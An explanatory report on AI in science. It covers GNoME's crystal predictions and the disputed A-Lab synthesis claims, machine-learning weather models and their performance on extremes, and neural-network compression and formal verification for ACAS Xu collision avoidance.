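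The first network learned from about 69,000 known and calculated materials. A program then generated candidates, mostly by swapping elements in existing crystals, and the network discarded those with unpromising predicted energies. DFT calculations checked the rest, and the results went into the training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of selected candidates that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent. By the end, the network's energy predictions were off by an average of 11 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom.

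"Stable" here means only that a compound would require energy to break up into other materials. Suppose elements A and B form two known compounds, A₃B with an energy of −300 meV per atom and AB₃ with −400. A half-and-half mixture of the two contains equal numbers of A and B atoms and averages −350. A predicted compound AB would be stable by 30 meV per atom if its energy were −380, and unstable by 20 if it were −330. On a graph of energy against composition, the lowest achievable energies form a boundary called the convex hull, and stable compounds lie on it.

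A material is judged stable only at absolute zero and only against the competitors on the list. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with earlier databases, but many of them competed with each other, and 381,000 remained on the hull after all had been added. The hull previously had about 48,000 entries, and GNoME's additions displaced at least 5,000 older materials that had been considered stable.

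Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, which is good evidence that the method finds real crystals. But chemists chose to make these compounds and succeeded, so they are a poor basis for estimating how many of the other 380,000 anyone could make.

### How the A-Lab makes and identifies a compound

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues took their targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, and cross-checked them against Google DeepMind's data. They wanted compounds on the hull or within 10 meV per atom of it, with no entry in the main database of experimentally determined structures. They removed radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, compositions that appeared in a handbook or a large collection of published recipes, and anything likely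 to react with air. That left 146 candidates, from which they picked 58 whose ingredients they could easily get.

For each target, a model trained on published recipes looked for similar known materials and proposed up to five sets of starting powders. A second model proposed a furnace temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays for eight minutes. If less than half of the product was the target, a planning algorithm tried other ingredients, avoiding reactions that would leave too little energy to drive the last step.

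In the X-ray measurement, layers of atoms reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles, which gives each crystal a characteristic pattern of peaks. A neural network used these patterns to identify the compounds in each sample. It was trained on simulated patterns for known compounds of the relevant elements and for the target, whose pattern came from its calculated structure. Another program then carried out a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a proposed structure until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The refinement also gives the proportion of each compound in the sample.

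The paper first appeared as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* and claimed 41 successes out of 58, or 71 per cent.

### The reanalysis

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised problems with the X-ray analysis soon after publication, and later joined Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton for a full review. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined 43 products, two of which the A-Lab had made with human help. They concluded that none was a new material. Of the 36 products that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, 35 had at least one of these problems:

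| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measurement too poorly to prove anything | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit was not the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed the predicted ordering of atoms, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

The most common problem involves compositional disorder. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own set of positions. But elements of similar size and charge are often distributed at random over the same set of positions, as sodium and potassium can be in a salt crystal. DFT requires a whole atom in every position, so the Materials Project lists only ordered structures. A predicted "new" compound may therefore be an ordered version of a compound that chemists have known for decades in disordered form.

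Chemists can use diffraction data to distinguish a predicted ordered compound from a random mixture, as with the target Mg₃NiO₄. The predicted ordering would have produced an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern lacks it. The spacing of the atoms also fits a random mixture. The repeating unit measures 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in the A-Lab's sample. The sample's value is about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide's to nickel oxide's, as expected if nickel atoms randomly replace a quarter of the magnesium. Chemists have studied such mixtures for years.

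For another target, containing magnesium, vanadium and copper, the identifying peak would have been at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10. Five more were probably disordered compounds related to the pigment Naples yellow and first reported in the 1980s.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they did not produce an alternative fit for every sample. X-rays can hardly distinguish order from disorder when two metals have nearly the same number of electrons, so some of the predicted compounds may have been present after all. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material must first rule out the known ones. That seems right for a paper with "novel materials" in its title, and the A-Lab paper had not done it. Leeman and colleagues accept that the lab made three compounds as predicted. Other groups had reported all three between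 2021 and 2023, too late to be in the records that GNoME's developers had used, so the results support the predictions, but the lab did not discover the compounds.

### How new and useful GNoME's crystals are

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found the same weakness in GNoME's much larger list, which by then held 384,870 entries. They reported "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once credible, novel and useful.

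Many entries in GNoME's list assign separate positions to metals that almost certainly mix, such as terbium and samarium. This artificial ordering lowers a crystal's symmetry, an effect visible across the whole list. The four most common symmetry types in the list all lack a centre of symmetry, and together they cover about 34 per cent of entries. Among the 24 most common types in the database of experimental structures, only one lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for 1 per cent of structures.

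Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and traced each to a known structure, usually by treating similar metals as interchangeable. Ten is a small sample. If about a quarter of the list had no known relative, a random sample of ten would still include none of those entries about one time in twenty. Cheetham and Seshadri expect the list to contain some new structure types, and they found its chemical compositions generally credible.

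More than 41,000 entries are of doubtful use because they contain radioactive elements such as actinium, which is available only in minute quantities. Cheetham and Seshadri also object to calling the entries "materials", because chemists normally reserve that word for compounds with a demonstrated function. The objection is partly about wording, but it matters to a battery engineer who reads that the supply of stable materials has grown tenfold.

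Disorder could be widespread among the GNoME structures. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used a machine-learning model to select the structures that chemists could probably make. Of the 55,619 selected structures with four elements, 39,067 (70 per cent) had at least three metals, two of them close enough in size to swap places. Similar size makes disorder possible but not certain.

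### The replies and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work with Yan Zeng, replied to Palgrave in December 2023 with extra data that he said confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World (2024), Ceder had "no doubt" that a human could refine the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Palgrave compared the automated refinement to the work of a complete novice. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, thought that the approach deserved prominent publication but that a knowledgeable person still had to work out what the lab had made.

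In the 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues write that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and the word no longer appears in the title. They removed from the list of successes one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. After refining all the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and judged four inconclusive. Referees reviewed this reanalysis, and the claimed success rate is now 36 of 57, or 63 per cent.

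The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces "either an ordered or partially disordered version" of the target. Under that rule, a disordered compound from the 1980s can count as a successful synthesis of a predicted ordered one. Leeman and colleagues reject the rule because ordering can change a material's magnetic and electrical behaviour. The corrected paper also says that, for each of the 36 successes, the diffraction pattern can be fitted satisfactorily only if the target is included, which seems to conflict with some of Leeman and colleagues' alternative fits. The paper no longer claims the discovery of 41 new materials, but the dispute over which materials the A-Lab made is not fully settled.

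### How a shared blind spot passes as confirmation

The A-Lab partly tested its predictions against the physical world, since 17 targets failed. But its identification network learned to recognise each target from the same ordered structure that the Materials Project had predicted. The team had given the lab no experimental reports of its targets, so if the furnace produced a known disordered version, the ordered target was probably the closest match available.

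The network's confidence score could not reveal this. The score came from running the network 100 times, with half of its connections randomly switched off each time, and counting how many runs agreed. All 100 versions were trained on the same list of compounds, so they could easily give the same wrong answer.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 samples contain 10 ordered targets, 60 disordered relatives and 30 unrelated mixtures. An automated check that cannot detect disorder passes 95 per cent of the targets, 95 per cent of the relatives and 5 per cent of the mixtures. The lab reports 68 successes, but fewer than 10 are the predicted compound. Running a thousand more samples would give the same proportion, because the errors are systematic.

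People also contributed to the mistake. When an automated fit was poor and the team suspected disorder, they tried a disordered structure instead, got a better fit and still recorded a success. The measurement had contradicted the predicted ordering, but the scoring rule did not account for this.

### Checks that would have caught it

An expert who refined each pattern and also tried to explain it with known compounds would have caught many of the errors. The A-Lab team refined the patterns manually and withdrew only four of its claimed successes, while the outside chemists rejected nearly all of them. The verdict seems to depend as much on what the expert compares the pattern with, and on what counts as success, as on the expert's skill.

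Measuring a second sample in the same way would probably repeat the error, so a different kind of measurement is more useful. One predicted compound of calcium, nickel and phosphate has almost the same X-ray pattern as a known compound without calcium. The pattern alone cannot show whether calcium entered the crystal, but an analysis of the elements in a pure sample could. Neutrons can distinguish some metals that are hard to tell apart with X-rays. Leeman and colleagues cite an independent group that determined the structure of a claimed barium compound and found that its layers were stacked differently than predicted.

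Software can also search for earlier discoveries of a material. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* (Widdowson and Kurlin, 2025) describes a program that finds the nearest known crystal by comparing the distances between atoms. Within seconds, it found near-duplicates of all 43 A-Lab materials in existing databases. Because the program ignores which element occupies each position, it can flag a familiar structure but cannot determine whether the metals in it are ordered.

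Disorder is easiest to check for before the experiment. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) describes classifiers trained on experimental crystals to predict which compositions tend to be disordered. A laboratory can then model the disorder explicitly or skip the target. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) notes that a novelty check has to include known disordered crystals, or it will count their ordered versions as discoveries.

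### Validation in 2025 and 2026

The Berkeley group has changed its analysis software. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that addresses the habit of looking only for the target by searching for every combination of compounds that could plausibly produce an X-ray pattern. The program adds one compound at a time, refines each combination and stops when another compound barely improves the fit. If several combinations fit well, it reports them all for an expert to choose between or a further measurement to distinguish.

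Dara still has two weaknesses. It is not designed to determine which atoms occupy which positions, so it can flag uncertainty about whether a structure is ordered but cannot resolve it. It also discards known compounds whose energy in the Materials Project is more than 100 meV per atom above the hull. This margin is generous, but an error in the Materials Project, the database used to propose targets, could still exclude the correct explanation from the search.

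Other tools also combine machine learning with physics. In *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026), a neural network proposes compounds, and a conventional refinement program checks them after a step that corrects small differences between database structures and real samples. *AutoXRD* (2026) lists several more programs that pair a search with refinement. Some laboratories that make molecules instead of solid powders already use more than one instrument. The *Peer Review File* for a chemistry laboratory with mobile robots describes workflows that use both nuclear magnetic resonance and mass spectrometry.

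*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the strictest recent test of predicted crystals, which was done without a robotic laboratory. The team used an electric arc to melt together the ingredients of 34 compounds that three public databases listed as stable or nearly so. They fitted both ordered and disordered structures to their measurements, and counted a compound as a discovery only if it was ordered and had not been reported before. Eight targets formed in the predicted structure or a close variant, and three of these were new compounds. Ten formed related but disordered structures. For three of those ten, the X-ray measurements could not rule out the predicted order. In two mixtures of aluminium, iron and cobalt, for instance, the extra peaks from ordering would have been at most 0.04 per cent as intense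 as the strongest peak.

Di Gianluca and colleagues then looked for a filter that would have predicted which targets formed. Eleven targets had a low estimated chance of disorder, an energy below the hull and a structure that remained stable in simulations of its vibrations. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. But the researchers chose these criteria after seeing the results, so the filter still needs to be tested on compounds that nobody has tried to make.

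## Weather forecasting by machine learning

Anyone can check a weather forecast within days, so forecasting is one of the most thoroughly tested uses of specialised analytical AI. On average, the best machine-learning models now forecast more accurately than the physics-based models that weather services have used for decades, and they need far less computing to run. Researchers still disagree about how well these models forecast weather more extreme than anything in their training data.

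### How a learned forecast works

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for the motion of air, heat and moisture in short time steps, which requires a supercomputer. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network trained on past weather data. Both kinds usually start from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere that combines new observations with a short physics-based forecast.

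Most of the training data comes from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF produced it by adjusting a physics-based model to fit decades of observations, so the learned models still rely a good deal on physics-based modelling.

Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, describe how ECMWF trained its own system. The network f_θ takes the state of the atmosphere six hours ago and now, and returns the state six hours ahead:

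x(t + 6 h) = f_θ(x(t), x(t − 6 h))

Here x contains temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at the surface and at 13 levels above it, for points about 30 km apart. For a ten-day forecast, the program repeats this step 40 times, using its own output as the new input. Because errors can build up, ECMWF trained the network first on single steps and then on chains of up to 12 steps, in which it had to continue from its own predictions. Training took about three days on a supercomputer. A ten-day forecast takes two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

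GraphCast, an earlier model from Google DeepMind, also takes six-hour steps. It passes information between points on several overlapping meshes, some coarse and some fine, so distant regions can influence a point within a single step.

Such a network can produce output that is physically impossible. An earlier version of AIFS often predicted negative rainfall, and sometimes more rain from convective showers than from all sources combined. ECMWF fixed both errors with a final layer that sets negative rainfall to zero and calculates convective rain as a fraction of the total, between 0 and 1. Rain forecasts also improved after the change.

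Improving a physics-based model can also make a learned model less accurate, by causing distribution shift in the learned model's inputs. In 2026 ECMWF prepared an upgrade to its physics-based model that changed its analyses. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that feeding the new analyses to the existing AIFS raised its errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20 per cent. ECMWF retrained AIFS on samples from the new system and switched both models over on the same day. A small loss of accuracy remained in the Arctic, probably because the samples included little winter data.

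### Why training on squared error flattens extremes

AIFS Single, the version of AIFS that makes one forecast at a time, learns by minimising the mean squared error, as many other learned models do. Suppose that Y is tomorrow's wind speed, which is uncertain, and f is the forecast. The expected squared error is

E[(Y − f)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − f)²

The forecast does not affect the first term, the variance of Y. The second term is zero when f equals E[Y], the average of all possible outcomes. A network trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to predict that average.

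In a hypothetical case, a storm will hit one of two towns with equal probability, bringing winds of 100 km/h there and 20 km/h in the other town. A forecast of 60 km/h for both towns is off by 40 km/h in each, which gives a mean squared error of 1,600. A forecast that picks one town is exactly right half the time and off by 80 km/h in both towns the other half, which gives an average of 3,200. Training on mean squared error therefore favours the 60 km/h forecast, even though neither town will get that wind. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a misplaced storm counts as an error both where it was forecast and where it struck.

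Forecasters have long dealt with uncertainty by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly. Developers can train a learned ensemble on a different measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better:

CRPS = (average distance from the forecasts to the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between two forecasts)

In the example, an ensemble that puts the storm over each town in half of its forecasts scores 40 − ½ × 40 = 20. The score is 40 if every forecast is 60 km/h, and it averages 40 if every forecast puts the storm over the same town. The best strategy is now to predict realistic storms in different places. ECMWF trained its learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, this way. It added random noise inside the network and compared two forecasts with the outcome at each training step.

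### Accuracy, cost and current use

ECMWF put AIFS Single into operation in February 2025 and AIFS ENS, which makes 51 forecasts at a time, in July. ECMWF (2025) announced that AIFS ENS would run "side by side" with the physics-based system. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF replaced both models with new versions and ended its experimental runs of GraphCast and three other outside models.

In *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (2025), Lang and Magnusson compared a year of the learned ensemble's forecasts with those of the physics-based one. The learned ensemble scored up to 25 per cent better for conditions above the surface and predicted near-surface temperature better at every range up to 15 days. But it was worse at predicting wind speed 10 metres above the ground, which matters for storm warnings.

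The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced three forecasting systems that use machine learning in December 2025. Its single-forecast model, AIGFS, is a Google DeepMind model that NOAA retrained on its own data. TechSpot reports that a 16-day forecast takes about 40 minutes and uses 0.3 per cent of the computing that NOAA's physics-based model needs, excluding the computing used for training. According to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026), the learned ensemble, AIGEFS, needs 9 per cent of the computing that the physics-based ensemble does, and in early tests its forecasts stayed useful for 18 to 24 hours longer. The third system combines the two ensembles, and NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* states that it consistently beats both.

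### How a better average can hide a worse forecast

These scores alone do not show whether a model is good enough for warnings, as another invented example illustrates. Two models forecast the temperature in a city for 100 days. On the last day, the temperature reaches a record 38 °C. The weather service issues a heat warning whenever the forecast is 35 °C or more.

| | Error on each of 99 ordinary days | Forecast for the record day | Root mean square error over 100 days |
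|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 °C | 32 °C | 1.16 °C |
| Model B | 1.5 °C | 36 °C | 1.51 °C |

Model A is 23 per cent better by root mean square error, but a service that relied on it would have issued no warning.

*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model from China, on storms from 2020 to 2024. The model predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Khanun in 2023.

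A score calculated only around storms can still miss an important error. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned ensembles, GenCast and FourCastNet 3, which had almost the same continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) over the whole globe. Around tropical cyclones, GenCast's CRPS was several per cent better, but for roughly the first six days of a forecast it underestimated the strongest winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did.

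### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a model can learn about violent storms from milder ones. They trained five networks of an earlier model, FourCastNet, on each of several versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. One version left out every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. A control version left out a random quarter but kept the strong cyclones. They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

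The forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 were typical. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and Category 5 corresponds to less than about 970 hPa in ERA5. Nearly all forecasts by the networks trained on the full data or the control version reached that level, though about a day late. The networks trained without strong cyclones never predicted a pressure below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken.

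All the networks had similar scores for global weather and predicted the cyclones' tracks about equally well. A forecaster would have seen no sign that anything was wrong and would have prepared for a much weaker storm.

Removing strong cyclones in only the Atlantic or only the western Pacific from the training data did much less harm. The networks still predicted very strong storms in the ocean whose examples were missing, apparently because they had learned from storms in the other ocean. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressure can be just as low, because different physical processes drive them.

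The experiment tested one model on one type of weather. Operational models are trained on data that includes Category 5 storms, so the result matters most for a future storm stronger than any on record.

### Dubai's record rain

In April 2024 a storm brought 60 mm of rain to the Dubai area in 12 hours. GraphCast and AIFS both predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, although the maximum for that area in their training data was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, concluded that the models had learned from similar storms in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere, which had brought as much rain or more, rather than predicting something unprecedented. When they retrained GraphCast with the rainfall in those storms capped at 30 mm, its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, while its forecasts of the winds and of global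 weather hardly changed.

GraphCast did worse on the heaviest rain worldwide. For five storms with 90 mm or more in 12 hours, it predicted between 30 and 60 mm five days ahead, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. The rarity of such storms is probably not the only reason for the low forecasts. Neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, and training them on long chains of forecast steps can make this worse. FuXi, a model optimised over chains of up to 13 days, predicted only about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead.

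### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each calendar month and every land point on a global grid, excluding Antarctica, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then found 162,751 heat values, 32,991 cold values and 53,345 wind values in 2020 that broke these records. One heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points, so the number of separate events is far smaller.

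GraphCast and FuXi predicted ordinary temperatures better than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, at most forecast ranges. For record-breaking temperatures, HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather at almost every range. The learned models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if each place had a soft limit on how extreme a forecast could be. The results for 2018 were similar.

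Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that this compares two different kinds of forecast. The learned models predict the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES calculates one possible outcome, which may by chance be extreme. Even a perfect forecast of the average would usually be too cool on record days, because those days turned out hotter than expected.

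Wessel and colleagues therefore compared two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a 25 per cent better CRPS overall than ECMWF's ensemble. For record heat, they used the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a record and 0 otherwise. On this measure, WeatherNext 2 was 24 per cent better than ECMWF's ensemble and WeatherGen was 21 per cent better.

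Some heat records were hotter than every forecast in an ensemble, so a forecaster would have had no warning of them. Depending on the forecast range, this happened for 39 to 45 per cent of records with the physics-based ensemble, but only 9 to 17 per cent with WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to 9 to 16 per cent, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often.

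These results depend on the choice of reference data. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analyses contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the operational analyses, on which both learned models had received their final training. Judged against ERA5, the learned ensembles lost much of their advantage, and for some hours of the day the physics-based ensemble predicted records better. Judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles again outperformed the physics-based one, by 7 to 19 per cent on the Brier score. However, about half of the records at those stations were hotter than any temperature the learned ensembles had predicted.

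The objection seems right about the comparison, but it may not explain all of Zhang and colleagues' findings. The gap between HRES and the learned models was widest at short range, when the average outcome should be close to the actual one. HRES also did better than GraphCast when Zhang and colleagues selected cases in which both had forecast a record, a selection that doesn't depend on how the weather turned out. Wessel and colleagues accept that learned models may still be poor at extrapolating, and they tested only heat in a single year.

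Weather services should use a learned ensemble for extreme heat warnings. A single forecast from a model trained on squared error can be several degrees too cool on the hottest day, even when the training has worked as intended.

### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it gets

Learned ensembles have also improved at predicting tropical cyclones, though unevenly. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted locations better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 cyclones in 2025. But its forecasts of peak winds were too low and less accurate than the physics-based ensemble's, partly because the ERA5 data used to train it shows cyclones as weaker than they were.

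*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a specialised model from Google DeepMind. It learns from global weather data and from an expert-checked record of nearly 5,000 cyclones that includes their observed wind speeds. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its five-day position forecasts were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. Its three-day forecasts of peak wind were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of NOAA's specialised hurricane model, an improvement about as large as physics-based models had made in ten years.

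This is good evidence that better training data can correct the weak winds. It is consistent with the experiment with the missing cyclones, because the new model learned from a record that includes very strong storms.

### Running both kinds of model side by side

Zhang and colleagues conclude that governments should keep funding physics-based models alongside learned ones, and ECMWF and NOAA run both. Forecasters gain most from a second model when it makes different mistakes from the first. Alet and colleagues simulated adding WeatherNext Cyclones to the averages of several models that the US National Hurricane Center uses as guidance. The error in a storm's position fell by 28 per cent on average, and the error in its strength by 6 per cent. The existing average was still better than WeatherNext Cyclones alone for strength at longer ranges.

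Two events in April 2025 show why forecasters benefit from seeing both machine-learned and physics-based forecasts. Lang and Magnusson report that AIFS ENS, the machine-learned ensemble, predicted a heatwave in France more accurately than the physics-based ensemble, whose forecasts were too cool even a day ahead. When Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to the southern Alps, both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated the rainfall, AIFS ENS by more.

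Learned models are less useful as checks on each other. Zhang and colleagues found that the models tended to make errors on the same records, perhaps because they were trained on the same data. At ECMWF, the learned and physics-based systems also start from the same analysis, so an error in it could affect both.

Most learned models need a physics-based model to supply their starting conditions, so a weather service that shut down its physics-based model to save money would lose those conditions as well as a second forecast for comparison. Researchers have begun to build models that forecast directly from observations, which could eventually remove this dependence.

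Public verification is a further safeguard, and few other industries let outsiders check a safety-related model as closely. ECMWF publishes scorecards and lists of known problems for AIFS, and it gave users test forecasts to try before the May 2026 upgrade. NOAA has a public verification page for its learned and combined ensembles. Outside researchers can use WeatherBench 2, a public archive of forecasts and reference data, as Zhang and Wessel both did.

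But most routine scores are averages, so they have the weakness shown by the invented heatwave. Tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5 per cent of the points in global climate simulations, so even large errors in them barely change a global score. For each type of hazard, services could also publish how many records were more extreme than every forecast in the ensemble, and how far predicted peak winds fell short.

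### Who answers for a missed warning

Weather services differ in who builds and runs the machine-learning models they use. ECMWF builds its own model, AIFS, and publishes it for others to run. NOAA adapted a company's model and runs the adapted version. Google runs WeatherNext Cyclones and sends its forecasts to the National Hurricane Center, whose forecasters began using them in their official forecast process during the 2025 season.

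In each case a public body decides what to tell the public, so it must answer for a missed warning. This seems reasonable as long as its forecasters can compare several models and overrule any of them. The company's responsibility is less clear and would depend on the contract and on national law. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models don't cover weather models.

A service also has less control over a model when it receives only the forecasts. It can check past forecasts against the weather, but it may be unable to retrain the model, run it on an unusual case or prevent changes to it during a hurricane season. Zhang told Physics World that some of the newest models from large technology companies are not publicly available, which makes independent testing harder. Google does publish the cyclone model's forecasts in real time, so outsiders can at least compare them with what happened.

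After a missed warning, investigators would need the forecasts exactly as the service received them, the version of the model that produced them and a record of why forecasters accepted or rejected them. Rerunning a later version would not show what the forecasters saw, and a learned ensemble can give different forecasts from the same starting point unless someone has saved its random seeds.

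## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Mid-air collisions are too rare for engineers to judge how safe a collision-avoidance system is by counting them. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, estimate that jet airliners now collide in mid-air about once in 650 million flight hours. Researchers have therefore tried to prove mathematically that these systems give the right advice.

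Researchers who try to prove how neural networks will behave mainly test their methods on a set of small networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved many statements about these networks, but other researchers later found encounters in which the same networks would steer an aircraft into a collision. The networks remain research prototypes, and the versions of ACAS X that regulators have accepted use tables of numbers instead.

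### How the table chooses its advice

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend in the last minute before a possible collision. Experts wrote its logic as a long list of if-then rules. As traffic grew, TCAS issued many unnecessary alerts, and changing one rule could have effects that were hard to predict. Its successor, the ACAS X family, replaces the rules with a table that a computer calculates in advance. One member of the family, ACAS Xu, can also advise turns, and the research on neural networks mostly concerns this turn advice.

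The horizontal table has seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height
- the previous advisory

Once a second, the system chooses one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten of these encounters would be an actual collision.

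The calculation treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. Designers assign a large penalty to a near collision and small penalties to alerts. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a near collision and 10 for a turn advisory. If turning would reduce the chance of a near collision from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the expected penalty is 20 for staying on course and 10 + 5 = 15 for turning, so the table contains a turn advisory. If turning would reduce the chance from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, the expected penalty is 5 for staying on course and 11 for turning, so the table contains no advisory.

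Most encounters last many seconds, so the computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. The cost of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = immediate cost + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest cost available in s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The computer has already calculated the lowest cost for each later state, so it can fill in the table one second at a time.

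### From two gigabytes to 45 small networks

The full calculation for ACAS Xu produces hundreds of gigabytes of numbers. Engineers reduced these to 120 million grid points with five scores each, which still take up more than 2 GB. Modern computers can easily store that much, but certified aircraft computers are often old, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) judged that a version under 120 MB would be small enough.

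The researchers trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores. Squared error was a poor training objective because the best two advisories often have similar scores, so a tiny error can swap their order. They therefore penalised errors more heavily when these made the best advisory look worse or another one look better. The network then matched 90 to 94 per cent of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72 to 74 per cent under squared error. It needed 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size, but took 50 times as long to run.

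To make the system faster, Julian and colleagues split the job between 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time input and five possible previous advisories. Only one network runs at a time, which made the system slightly faster than the table. In simulations with noisy sensors, there were 147 near collisions per million encounters with the table and 185 with the first set of 45 networks. After two changes to the training data, the networks' figure fell to 145, about the same as the table's. The networks still reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table, in 3.1 per cent of encounters compared with 2.7 per cent.

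### Proving a property with Reluplex

Simulations cover only a finite number of encounters. Formal verification mathematically proves that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied it to prototype ACAS Xu networks with six hidden layers of 50 units each.

One property in the Reluplex paper concerns an intruder almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. If the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within 3.4 degrees of dead ahead, and both aircraft are flying at more than 950 feet per second, the network must never output "clear of conflict". The solver, also called Reluplex, searches for an input that violates this property. The property is proved if the solver shows that no such input exists.

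The difficulty comes from the rectified linear units (ReLUs) in the network. Each one returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, which is written max(0, x). Take a tiny network with one input x and two such units:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose the solver must check whether an input x between −1 and 1 can give an output y above 1. Each unit can return anything from 0 to 1, so a simple bound on their sum is 2, which is too loose to rule this out. The solver can instead split the problem into two cases. If x is zero or positive, the second unit returns 0 and y = x. If x is negative, the first unit returns 0 and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, so the property holds.

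A network with n such units has up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so computer scientists expect the worst-case running time to grow exponentially with network size.
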